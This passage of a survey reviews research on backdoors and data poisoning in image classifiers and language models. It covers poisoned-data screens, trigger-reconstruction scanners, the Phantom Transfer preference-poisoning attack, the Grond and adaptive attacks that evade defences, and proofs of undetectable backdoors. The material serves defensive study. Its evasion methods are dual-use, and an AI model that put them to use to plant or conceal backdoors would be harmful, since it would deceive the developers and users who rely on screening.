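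Xu and colleagues tried to evade the defence in two ways. They hid random parts of a clean-label trigger or made it fainter so that the suspect model would learn it less confidently, and they mixed features from two classes to confuse CLIP. The attack success rate after the defence was still at most 2.4%. Some samples with weak triggers escaped the split, but they evidently had too little effect to preserve the backdoor.

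The defence works less well when CLIP doesn't recognise the classes. On a dataset of house numbers, CLIP's accuracy was 13.4%, compared with about 10% for guessing among ten digits, and one attack with an almost invisible trigger still succeeded 100% of the time after the defence. On CIFAR-100, the defence kept working even when Xu and colleagues added noise to CLIP's output until its accuracy fell to 11.6%. Those noisy predictions were still informative because guessing among 100 classes would give only 1%, so an encoder's accuracy should be judged relative to chance.

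CLIP could also have a backdoor itself. In the worst case that Xu and colleagues tested, CLIP had the same trigger and target class as the suspect model, and the ASR after the defence was still only 0.1%. This result is only partly reassuring because they used the BadNets trigger, which S_model can detect without CLIP's help.

### The path of a sample through the layers

A stop sign with a backdoor trigger might resemble other stop signs in a network's early layers and speed-limit signs only in the later ones. Even if it is hard to tell apart from real speed-limit signs in the later layers, the way its representation changes from layer to layer may be unusual.

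Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *TED-LaST*, measure an input's path through the network's layers using trusted clean samples. At each layer, they rank the clean samples by distance from the input and record the rank of the nearest one from the input's predicted class. Suppose a clean speed-limit sign has ranks of 6, 4, 2, 1 and 1 over five layers, while a triggered stop sign that the network classifies as a speed-limit sign has ranks of 40, 35, 30, 12 and 1. At the last layer, the nearest clean sample to each is a speed-limit sign, but the ranks change by a total of 5 for the clean sign and 39 for the triggered one.

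TED, an earlier version of the method, compared these paths with those of clean samples from every class. TED-LaST compares an input only with clean samples of its predicted class, which makes small deviations easier to detect. It also gives more weight to layers where that class is clearly separated from the others.

Mo and colleagues tested TED and TED-LaST on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned CIFAR-10 samples, using Qi and colleagues' Adaptive-Blend and Adaptive-Patch attacks, which evade clustering. They report precision (the share of flagged samples that are poisoned) and the F1 score, which combines precision with recall (the share of poisoned samples found). Calculated from these two scores, recall on Adaptive-Blend was about 57% for TED and 93% for TED-LaST. On Adaptive-Patch, it was about 70% for TED and 91% for TED-LaST.

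Further tests combined the methods behind those attacks with a trigger whose target class depends on the source class or the trigger's strength. In the hardest of these tests on CIFAR-10, TED-LaST still found about 80% of the poisoned samples. But these are general ways of hiding a trigger, and an attacker could instead design the poisoned samples to imitate the path of a clean sample.

The precision of around 94% would not carry over to a typical training set, because TED-LaST wrongly flags about 5% of clean samples by design. In a CIFAR-10 training set with 150 poisoned images, it might find 140 of them but would also flag about 2,500 clean ones, so only one flagged image in 19 would be poisoned. It may also find fewer than 140. The adaptive attacks normally poison only 150 training images, so the 1,000 test samples were probably test images with full-strength triggers, which may be easier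 to detect than the weaker triggers in the training data.

The need for trusted data is another limitation. TED-LaST used 200 clean samples per class, or 2,000 for CIFAR-10 and 8,600 for the 43 classes of German traffic signs, equivalent to more than a fifth of the traffic-sign training set.

### Whether the prediction survives changes to the input

If a trigger overrides everything else in an image, changing the rest of the image should have little effect on the model's prediction. STRIP, a method from 2019, blends the suspect image with a series of random clean images and records the predictions. For a clean stop sign, the predictions should vary across several classes. If the model still classifies an image with a strong trigger as a speed-limit sign every time, the entropy of the predictions is close to zero, and STRIP flags the image.

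In Mo and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, STRIP detected about 99% of samples with an ordinary square trigger. When they added correctly labelled images with the same trigger to the training data, it detected only about 4%. It also detected about 4% of Adaptive-Blend samples and 1% of Adaptive-Patch samples. Correct labels teach the model to combine the trigger with the rest of the image, which violates STRIP's assumption.

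SCALE-UP, a 2023 method, instead multiplies the image's pixel values by increasing factors and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Xu and colleagues tested a later refinement, MSPC, which cut the ASR to 0.3% for BadNets but left it at 54.2% for WaNet and 89.4% for one clean-label attack.

TeCo, which applies corruptions of increasing severity to an image, did little better in Mo and colleagues' tests, finding about half of the Adaptive-Blend samples but only about 1% of the Adaptive-Patch ones. These methods are a reasonable first check for simple triggers, but if an attacker has tried to hide the trigger, a clean result is very weak evidence that the samples are not poisoned.

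### Images with captions, and the choice of encoder

Datasets of captioned images have no fixed classes, but a defender can check whether images and captions agree across the whole collection. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *TraceGuard*, do this with existing image and text encoders, before training any model on the data. One of their measures takes the k images most similar to image i and averages the similarity between its caption and theirs:

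support(i) = average of cos(caption_i, caption_j) over the k neighbours j

A picture of a bus with a caption about bananas would get low support, because similar pictures have captions about buses. Other measures identify phrases that recur across the dataset, and captions that fit their neighbours better when a phrase is removed. These are meant to detect the combined effect of the poisoned pairs, which must teach the model the same association even when each pair is plausible.

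TraceGuard ranks the samples in five ways using six such measures and counts how often each sample falls in the top 10%. It then selects a group of samples with high counts, refines the group using shared phrases or sharp drops in the measures, and deletes it. The size of this group determines how much data to delete, so the user doesn't have to guess the poison rate.

Across 19 attack set-ups, TraceGuard removed an average of 98.4% of the poisoned samples and 5.4% of the clean ones. The best competing filter removed 46.9% of the poisoned samples and 23.0% of the clean ones. When models were trained on the data TraceGuard had filtered, the attack success rate was at most 1% in 13 of the set-ups.

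Removing most of the poison did not always stop the attack. TraceGuard removed 91.3% of the poison in an attack called ToxicTextCLIP, which still succeeded 94.0% of the time. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned samples that TraceGuard had found, and the attack success rate was 79.0%. The rate was 1.6% when they removed all the poison, so the few samples that TraceGuard missed were enough to sustain the attack.

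TraceGuard also deleted 5–10% of the samples in poison-free datasets from a single source and 20% of the samples in one that mixed sources. More worryingly, it missed the poison from an attack called BadCLIP++ at all four tested poisoning rates below 5%.

Li and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of TraceGuard. When the attacker altered the images and used four different phrasings of the target text, TraceGuard found only 1% of the BadCLIP++ poison. But these changes also cut the attack's success rate without any defence from 87.4% to 8.1%. Another attack lost less of its undefended success rate when it used two phrasings. TraceGuard found 12.7% of its poison, and its success rate after filtering rose from 1.6% to 16.5%.

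The results also depend on which encoder computes the similarities, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. An encoder that represents two kinds of image almost identically can't reveal a sample that has been moved from one to the other. Xu and colleagues found a modest version of this problem when they replaced CLIP with SigLIP and ImageBind. After their defence, the average attack success rate was 2.3% with SigLIP and 1.5% with ImageBind, compared with 0.2% with CLIP. For attacks with triggers that are faint or vary by image, the average with SigLIP was 5.3%.

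Screening with at least two encoders is therefore sensible, preferably ones trained on different data, so that they are less likely to miss the same poison or contain the same backdoor. A sample that only one encoder flags still deserves attention, because the other may have missed the problem. Deleting everything that either encoder flags loses more clean data, however. If each wrongly flags 5% of the clean samples, this could remove up to 10% of them. Testing the encoders on a copy of the dataset with known poisoned samples added can show which ones are worth using.

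### Text with no visible sign of poisoning

In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe poisoned text that is much harder to screen. They told one language model, the teacher, to love a target such as the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary prompts concisely. They then deleted every answer that mentioned the target, using about 100 search patterns and a second language model as a judge. This left short answers to questions on topics such as temperature conversion and grammar. Other models fine-tuned on these answers still came to favour the target, even when they were from a different developer than the teacher.

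The main attack is data poisoning but not a backdoor, because it uses no trigger and the fine-tuned model favours the target all the time. Draganov and colleagues measured success by giving the model 50 versions of the prompt "name your favourite…" and counting the answers that named the target. Models trained on clean answers scored near zero.

They tried eleven defences on the data. The table shows the share of answers that named the target after several of them, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the fine-tuned model:

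| Defence | Reagan | Catholicism | UK | Stalin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete 10% at random (control) | 78% | 66% | 36% | 59% |
| Judge that knows the attack and target | 68% | 46% | 32% | 55% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 24% | 32% | 52% | 22% |
| Activation Clustering | 64% | 56% | 30% | 49% |
| Spectral Signatures | 78% | 72% | 36% | 65% |
| SPECTRE | 82% | 56% | 36% | 57% |
| Classifier trained on known poison | 56% | 34% | 36% | 0% |

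The judge failed most strikingly, flagging at most 5.8% of the samples even though it was given exact details of how the attack worked. A similar judge removed all the poisoned samples in a more conventional backdoor attack, so general weakness doesn't explain the failure.

The failure of the three clustering screens is less informative because every sample in these datasets was poisoned, so there was no clean majority to distinguish the poisoned samples from. The screens also used representations from an outside text encoder rather than from a model trained on the poisoned data.

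Paraphrasing cut the attack's success on GPT-4.1 Mini by more than half for three of the four targets, although Draganov and colleagues call the reductions marginal. It had less effect on the larger GPT-4.1, where mentions of Catholicism fell only from 64% to 44%. The test used 50 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little.

Mixing in clean data may help more than filtering. When Draganov and colleagues combined poisoned and clean samples, the attack's success depended on the share of poisoned samples rather than their number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples was about as effective as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Adding enough trusted data should therefore weaken the attack, but 40% of the samples in both of these datasets were poisoned. The researchers note that in earlier work on backdoors, the number of poisoned samples mattered more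 than their share, so adding clean data isn't a general remedy.

In a version with a trigger, prompts related to Ronald Reagan made the model favour Catholicism. The backdoor worked even though half of the 50,000 training samples were clean, and it survived both the informed judge and paraphrasing.

Questioning the finished model was more useful for detecting the main attack. A judge noticed something odd in 100% of evaluations of poisoned models and 30% of those of a clean model, but questioning was much less effective on the version of the attack with a trigger. The experiments only tested preferences expressed in short answers, so they don't show whether the same poisoning method could plant more complex behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

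### Choosing a screen

The choice depends mainly on what the defender has besides the suspect data:

| Available to the defender | Screen to run | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Control of training, but no trusted data or outside model | Decoy shortcut, tested first on a planted faint trigger | Triggers for which the decoy is too small or too large |
| An encoder that recognises the classes | CLIP-guided filtering, repeated with a second encoder | Poison in classes that the encoders recognise poorly |
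| Captioned images and suitable encoders | TraceGuard | Attacks with little poison or varied wording |
| About 200 trusted samples per class and a trained model | TED-LaST | Poison that follows a normal path through the layers |
| A few clean images and a trained model | STRIP, as a quick first check | Triggers that the attacker has tried to hide |
| Text for fine-tuning | Word counts and a language-model judge, followed by tests of the fine-tuned model | Poison spread thinly over ordinary answers |

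A defender with several of these resources should combine screens that rely on different signals. For example, CLIP-guided filtering can find wrong labels that the model learns slowly, and a decoy shortcut can trap a trigger in correctly labeled images. Running STRIP and SCALE-UP together adds less, because both assume that the trigger overrides the rest of the image.

When a screen finds no poison, the result is least informative about small attacks. The main tests of the decoy shortcut used a poison rate of 10%, and those of CLIP-guided filtering mostly used 5%, but Qi and colleagues' adaptive attacks needed poisoned samples with the target label to make up only 0.3% of CIFAR-10. To learn whether a screen would catch so little poison, the defender can plant that amount in a copy of her dataset and measure how much the screen removes.

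## Inspecting a finished model without its training data

A defender who has only a finished model, and perhaps a few clean examples, can search for a change to the input that makes the model misbehave, look for unusual weights, or compare the model with a version she trusts. Searching for an input change works fairly well on image classifiers, which have a short list of possible outputs, but much less well on language models.

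### Reconstructing a trigger in an image classifier

Neural Cleanse, a method from 2019, looks for small changes that make a network assign any picture to a particular class. Making a network classify a stop sign as a warning sign normally takes large changes to the picture. But if the network has a backdoor that a small yellow square activates, changing a few pixels is enough to make it assign any picture to the backdoor's target class.

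The defender takes some clean images and picks a class t. She then searches for a pattern p and a mask m, which has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel and sets how much of the pattern replaces the original. If x is the clean image and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel, the altered image is

z = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p

An optimiser adjusts m and p to minimise

classification error for class t + constant × size of m

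The first term pushes the network to assign every altered image to class t, and the second keeps the change small. The defender repeats this for every class and compares the sizes of the masks.

Suppose the masks for ten classes have sizes of 84, 88, 92, 95, 97, 99, 101, 105, 110 and 12. The median is 96, and the median distance from it is 6.5. Multiplying that distance by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation, which gives about 9.6. The mask of size 12 is 84 below the median, or 8.7 of these units, well above the usual threshold of 2. The defender now has a suspected target class and an approximate trigger, and she can use the trigger to remove the backdoor.

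Neural Cleanse searches only for changes that a mask and a pattern can express. WaNet's trigger warps the image, so no single pattern reproduces it. The comparison between classes also needs one class to stand out, which won't happen if the attacker targets every class. Some classes are easy to reach even without a backdoor. When Yang and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on clean models trained on 40 classes of small photographs, the method raised a false alarm in 90% of trials.

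### Ignoring a class's ordinary features

Yang and colleagues designed class subspace orthogonalization to make a backdoor stand out from a class's ordinary features. A linear classifier, where the score of class k for an input y is w_k · y, shows how it works. For each class, a simple detector finds the highest score any input of length 1 can reach, which is the length of w_k. It flags a class whose maximum is unusually high.

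Suppose a clean class with very distinctive features has weights (6, 0, 0), and the target class has weights (0, 3, 4), where the 3 comes from its ordinary features and the 4 from the trigger. For inputs of length 1, the maximum scores are 6 and 5, so the target class doesn't stand out. If the detector can use only inputs at right angles to the class's own clean examples, the clean class's maximum drops to 0, because all its weight is on ordinary features, while the target class's drops only to 4.

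This is exact only if the weights of a clean class are a combination of its training examples, as they are for some linear classifiers. For a deep network, Yang and colleagues use ten clean images per class to learn which internal features the network needs to recognise that class. They then change the detector's search to minimise

detector's usual objective + λ × similarity to the class's ordinary features

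where the similarity is an average cosine similarity with negative values counted as zero.

They added this penalty to Neural Cleanse and to MMBD, a detector that looks for an input on which the network scores one class furthest above all the others. On CIFAR-10, they again ran 50 trials for each percentage, and they counted a detection only if the method also named the right target class.

| Model tested (poison rate) | Neural Cleanse | With the penalty | MMBD | With the penalty |
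|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, correctly cleared | 72% | 70% | 86% | 96% |
| BadNets (0.1%) | 90% | 100% | 82% | 92% |
| WaNet (5%) | 26% | 54% | 90% | 88% |
| Trigger varies by image (5%) | 44% | 74% | 76% | 84% |
| Clean-label (5%) | 0% | 4% | 30% | 76% |
| Slightly reduced colours (1%) | 0% | 18% | 0% | 36% |

The penalty helps in most cases, and for MMBD it also reduces false alarms. But even the best detector here misses nearly two-thirds of the backdoors in the last row. When WaNet's trigger worked on only one source class, MMBD with the penalty found it in 20% of trials.

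Yang and colleagues used the lowest poison rates at which each attack still worked. UNICORN, another trigger-reconstruction method, had a published detection rate of 95% for BadNets at a poison rate of 5%, but in these tests its detection rate was 54% at a poison rate of 0.1%. A detector's published rate may therefore be a poor predictor of how well it detects attacks that poison as little data as possible.

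### Traces in the weights

A model's weights may reveal a backdoor that the images and representations do not. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 attacks against 17 defences. The attacks were designed to be hard to notice in the images or in the representations, but defences that work on the weights could easily counter them. The backdoors still depended on a few prominent neurons, which respond much more strongly when the trigger is present.

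A defender can look for such neurons without any images by calculating how sensitive each neuron is. If a neuron simply adds up its weighted inputs, a change in the input can alter the output by at most the size of the change times the length of the weight vector. If the weights are (0.1, 0.2, 0.2), the length is 0.3, and an input change of size 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.03. If they are (3, 4, 0), the length is 5, and the same change can move the output by up to 0.5. A neuron that has to react to a faint trigger probably needs to be sensitive like the second one.

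However, much of this evidence is about removing backdoors. A method that prunes the most sensitive neurons will prune some in a clean model too, so a defender can't tell from its success against known backdoors whether a particular model has one.

Xu and colleagues also showed how an attacker can reduce the trace. Their attack, Grond, repeatedly weakens the most sensitive neurons during training, so the backdoor spreads across many others. It withstood four pruning defences and five fine-tuning defences better than any of the 12 earlier attacks, and it resisted five methods for detecting backdoored models. Adding the same step to other attacks made most of them harder to remove.

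Grond requires control over training, and an attacker who can only poison a dataset can't prune the victim's network while it trains. The finding that the earlier attacks left prominent neurons is therefore more relevant to data poisoning.

### Searching a language model for its trigger

An optimiser can search for an image trigger in small steps because pixel values can change gradually. Text consists of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, with nothing halfway between two tokens. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. A language model also has no short list of classes to check one by one.

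*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each backdoor makes its model comply with harmful requests, label harmful prompts as safe, write in a negative tone, or disparage a particular person. The triggers range from a single token to a style of writing. In the benchmark's scenario, the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or a clean version of the model.

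The simplest way to search for a trigger is to try tokens one at a time. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to around 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A real search would be harder, because the researchers included the trigger in the list and put every candidate in the position the trigger had occupied during training.

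Even when the planted trigger ranks first, the ranking can be of little use, because many other tokens also produced the behaviour. In one 8-billion-parameter model, the planted trigger overcame refusals 97% of the time, but the median rate for the other candidates was 53%. In a 4-billion-parameter model trained to label harmful prompts as safe, 97% of random tokens also caused this mislabelling. In another model of the same size, the planted trigger ranked only 345th.

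*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) similarly reports that, in two 7-billion-parameter models, words other than the planted triggers produced harmful answers. When a trigger has a meaning, related ideas can also activate the backdoor. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model on various ways of referring to one US politician, the names of two others activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time.

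Finding any of these substitutes is reason enough not to deploy a model, because a model that so many random tokens can push into harmful behaviour is unsafe, whoever is responsible. Finding the exact trigger matters more for tracing the attack or blocking triggered prompts.

Ordinary benchmarks can also show signs of a backdoor. Accuracy on three tests of general ability hardly changed in the backdoored models, but accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, changed by up to about 10 percentage points. It fell with backdoors that suppressed refusals and rose with those that changed the model's tone. However, these changes were measured against a model fine-tuned on the same clean data, and the defender in this scenario doesn't have such a model.

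### Telling a trigger from a jailbreak

Hughes and colleagues also tried gradient-based prompt search, which alters a short suffix token by token to make a chosen response more likely. The search never found the planted trigger, but it did find jailbreaks, which are strings that get the model to comply with harmful requests without using the backdoor.

To separate the two, they measured how closely refusal depends on the weights that normally produce it. Let B be how strongly the model's representation of a prompt points in a direction associated with refusing. They calculated the mixed second derivative

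M = ∂²B / ∂θ ∂x

where θ stands for the weights of the last few layers and x for the input. M describes how a small change in the input alters the influence of those weights on refusal. Its largest singular value, σ₁, is the size of that effect in the direction where it is greatest. The score of a candidate c is

ρ(c) = σ₁ with c in the prompt ÷ σ₁ without it

If σ₁ is 10 for a prompt and falls to 2 when the candidate is added, ρ is 0.2. The reasoning is that a jailbreak weakens refusal but leaves its mechanism in use, while a trigger bypasses that mechanism. Keeping only candidates with a ρ of at most 0.8 and an attack success rate (ASR) of at least 30% removed most of the false triggers and retained nearly all the planted ones.

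In a post about the benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues report that a scan using this curvature score recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for two versions of gradient-based search. The comparison favors the scan, which picks from a list that apparently included the trigger, whereas gradient-based search has to assemble the string itself. The plain token search ranked the trigger first in half of its tests, so curvature probably helps mainly by filtering out jailbreaks. Curvature also doesn't always isolate the exact trigger, since the names of the two other politicians scored between 0.14 and 0.22 and would pass the filter too.

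### Searching without knowing the attacker's aim

Hughes and colleagues argue that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until its trigger appears, and that a defender can't find it without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. A language model contains countless rules that resemble backdoors. An instruction to answer in Spanish, for example, completely changes the model's output but isn't an attack. A search for anything that changes the model's behaviour would therefore raise many false alarms.

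A defender who knows a backdoor's harmful behaviour may still be unable to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assumed the defender has this knowledge and looked for triggers with a meaning, such as a statement about the date. They recovered these triggers in toy models but not in more realistic ones.

Other methods find traces of a backdoor even when the attacker's aim is unknown. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner developed at Microsoft that relies on language models' tendency to memorise training data. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, using 510 different settings for how the model picks tokens. Backdoored models often respond by reproducing poisoned training examples, including the trigger. The scanner then collects strings that recur in the output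 and breaks them into short candidate triggers.

Next, it scores each candidate by adding up three measurements:

loss = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × likelihood of the usual answer

The first term measures how much the model draws on the candidate when processing the rest of the prompt. It is low for a real trigger, which the model handles almost separately. The second term is low when the candidate makes the output very predictable, and the third is low when the candidate makes the model's usual answer unlikely. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

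It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence, and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the true rate could still be as high as about 20%. The 41 models are also less varied than their number suggests, because Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them with the same trigger and target sentence.

Finding the candidates requires no knowledge of the attacker's aim, which is evidence against the claim that a good backdoor leaves no trace. But the final comparison depends on the kind of behaviour, with one score for unusually similar answers and another for security flaws in code. A backdoor that makes a model subtly favour one company would probably need a new score. Bullwinkel and colleagues also note that they mainly tested fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions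 of the trigger. That would make partial reconstructions less useful.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect model at all. The method requires the base model from which someone fine-tuned the suspect, along with a few clean fine-tunes of it. Let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and in a trusted reference model, and x_k the usual representation of token k where it enters that matrix. For each token, Khilar calculates

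σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_k‖

over several matrices in a layer, which measures how much the fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token. Raw scores are almost useless, because fine-tuning affects some tokens strongly whatever the data. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the raw scores had a correlation of 0.78. The method therefore compares each token with its own mean μ and standard deviation s among the clean models:

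z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose one token scores 50, with a clean mean of 48 and a standard deviation of 4. Its z is only 0.5. A token that scores 12, with a clean mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1, has a z of 6 and is much more suspicious.

In Khilar's main test, on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted. Khilar fixed the procedure before designing the triggers for one of the models. Khilar also froze the table of token representations during fine-tuning, so the most obvious place to look for the trigger held no trace of it. But the task was answering simple questions about capital cities, and the results may not carry over to much larger models.

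An attacker who knows the method and controls training can defeat it. When Khilar added the score for the trigger's tokens to the training objective as a penalty, the method failed on both designs tested, while the backdoors still worked 100% of the time. It also failed on all eight models in which the attacker froze the first 13 layers and then filled them with random noise. A poison-only attacker can't add a penalty or freeze layers, so the results on the 14 ordinary backdoors are a better guide to that threat.

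Hiding a backdoor can make it less effective, even when the attacker controls training. Hughes and colleagues trained backdoored models to match a clean model's behavior and internal computations on ordinary prompts. This reduced the average attack success rate of backdoors meant to bypass refusals from about 39% to 9%, although backdoors that changed the model's tone still worked in several smaller models.

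These results suggest that an inspector can find a suspicious trigger without knowing the attacker's aim, but usually needs to know it to decide whether the trigger is malicious. Khilar's method can identify a token and Microsoft's scanner can produce a phrase, but someone still has to decide which changes in the model's behaviour are unacceptable.

### Features that different backdoors share

If backdoors with different aims work in similar ways inside a model, a defender could use a known backdoor to detect others. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues tested this in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) using sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands. The researchers ran the same triggered prompts through clean and backdoored models and recorded which features changed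 most.

In an 8-billion-parameter model, five features were among the ten that changed most for at least two of three backdoors. Suppressing one of these features in a model with a different backdoor, in sentiment classification, cut that backdoor's success by 96%. For a similar backdoor planted by editing the weights directly, suppressing any single one of the features cut success by at most 42%. The shared features therefore affect behaviour, but some backdoors rely on them more than others.

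Detection worked less well. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a classifier on prompts for one backdoor and tested it on prompts for other backdoors in six models. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen triggered prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.60 and 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts follow bell curves of equal width, then at an AUROC of 0.80, a threshold that flags 1% of clean prompts catches only about 13% of triggered ones. On the largest model, a simpler probe for misaligned behaviour did slightly better than the classifier.

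The classifier also needs a prompt that contains the trigger, which someone inspecting a finished model doesn't know. It could monitor a model in use or help rank candidates from another search, but it can't show that an untriggered model is clean. Using it doesn't require knowing the new backdoor's aim, so it is a partial counterexample to Hughes and colleagues' claim.

### What an attacker can provably hide

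Better methods may find many of the backdoors that current ones miss, but there are proofs that no practical method can succeed against some attackers. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to sell a secret way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

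The first construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a component to the network that checks the application's minor details for a valid signature and changes the decision if it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the key can feasibly find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes that the bank can only query the model. Someone who can read the weights might notice the extra component.

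The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models whose first layer is made of fixed random numbers. The company runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data but chooses random numbers with a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern efficiently would require efficiently solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that a different problem is hard.

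Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend this kind of result to deep networks. They require three things:

- The first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses n inputs into a smaller number, m.
- The later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much.
- The inputs are whole numbers within a limited range, as pixel values are.

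The distributions of honest and backdoored models then differ by at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. If n is 10,000 and m is 100, this is 0.1. If a model is equally likely to be honest or backdoored, even a test with unlimited computing power would classify it correctly at most about 55% of the time.

This backdoor gives the trainer a secret change that can be added to any input, making the input quite different but barely affecting the model's output. It doesn't force a chosen output. Finding two very different inputs with nearly the same output is infeasible without the secret if the Learning With Errors problem, which also underlies modern encryption schemes, is hard. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that in one of the 2022 constructions, someone without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than the backdoor's.

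All these proofs concern a malicious trainer who alters the network or chooses its random numbers. They don't show that poisoned data can produce an equally well-hidden backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that it probably can't, given the success of spectral screens. A customer could also guard against maliciously chosen random numbers by supplying her own and requiring proof that the trainer used them. However, such proofs make training take much more computation, and they are less useful if the trainer also designs the training method.

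### Limits for poisoned data

Khaddaj and colleagues argued in 2023 that, without assumptions about the data, a trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. Suppose every speed-limit sign in one town has a small yellow sticker from its manufacturer, and a dataset includes many photographs of these signs. An attacker could produce the same dataset by adding the stickers to the pictures. Training on either dataset gives the same model, so inspecting the model cannot reveal whether an attacker added the stickers.

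This limit applies to poisoned data, but it concerns explaining where a rule came from, which a defender often doesn't need to do. If a sticker makthe model misread stop signs, the model needs fixing whether or not poisoned data caused the error. Detection becomes possible once the defender assumes something about how triggers differ from ordinary features. Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger requires an unusually small change to the image.

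*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves a result that favours the defender when a backdoor enters a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If a training procedure can learn the backdoor's secret rule from 1,000 labelled examples, a defender with 1,000 similar examples can run the same procedure and learn it too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way.

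Kaneko tested this with four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the list, the attackers' models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new inputs, and the defenders reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule depended on a secret combination of all 16 numbers, both sides did no better than guessing. The attackers' models had memorised many of their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

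The proof leaves out poison that the attacker optimises at the pixel level, so it doesn't cover many clean-label attacks. It also assumes that the defender already has labelled examples of triggered and untriggered inputs, which someone with only a finished model lacks. Kaneko tried to obtain them with an existing trigger-reconstruction method for text, testing it on backdoors that required all of the trigger's strings to appear together. When the trigger had one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy even with 10,000 examples.

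## Measuring how long a backdoor survives fine-tuning, and why some last

People usually fine-tune a downloaded model on their own data, and many do so again whenever new data arrives. This can weaken a backdoor, because the new data normally doesn't contain the trigger and networks tend to lose behaviour they are no longer trained on. Some backdoors fade after a single round of fine-tuning, but others still work after 25 passes through the new data, and a few start working only once the user has fine-tuned the model.

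### The test

To measure durability, a researcher fine-tunes the backdoored model on clean data, saves checkpoints, and records the attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy at each one. Clean accuracy matters because aggressive enough fine-tuning will remove any backdoor by ruining the whole model. Measuring ASR also requires the trigger, so a defender can run this test only on a backdoor she planted or already knows about.

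One run is weak evidence, because at least four settings affect the result:

- the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step
- weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step
- the amount of clean data and the number of passes through it
- which layers the fine-tuning may change

It also helps to fine-tune a backdoor-free model the same way and count how many triggered inputs it assigns to the target class anyway.

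Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, reduce the resulting curve to one number. The survivability of a backdoor is the largest number of clean updates through which the ASR stays above a chosen threshold. Suppose the ASR after five successive updates is as follows:

| Update | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASR | 98% | 90% | 72% | 49% | 30% |

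Survivability is three with a 50% threshold and two with an 80% threshold. With a 25% threshold it is at least five, because the test stopped before the ASR fell that far.

Survivability is a convenient measure, but it leaves out important detail. A backdoor with an ASR of 49% counts as gone, although it still works about half the time. Updates also have no standard size. Li and colleagues defined one as five passes through a new dataset, so their survivability figures can't be compared with those from other papers. The ASR can also recover, as in a language model experiment described below, where it rose from 4% after the first round of clean fine-tuning to 17% after the second. The full ASR curve is therefore worth reporting alongside the survivability.

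### How much the settings matter

Li and colleagues considered a model whose owner keeps updating it as the data it sees changes. They trained a small image classifier on half of CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, and then updated it 15 times on clean images whose colours shifted a little further each time. Without the updates, accuracy would have fallen from 92% to 74%. They ran a similar experiment on handwritten digits, rotating them by another four degrees at each update. BadNets, a blended trigger and WaNet all started with an ASR of at least 99% and faded over the updates, while clean accuracy held steady.

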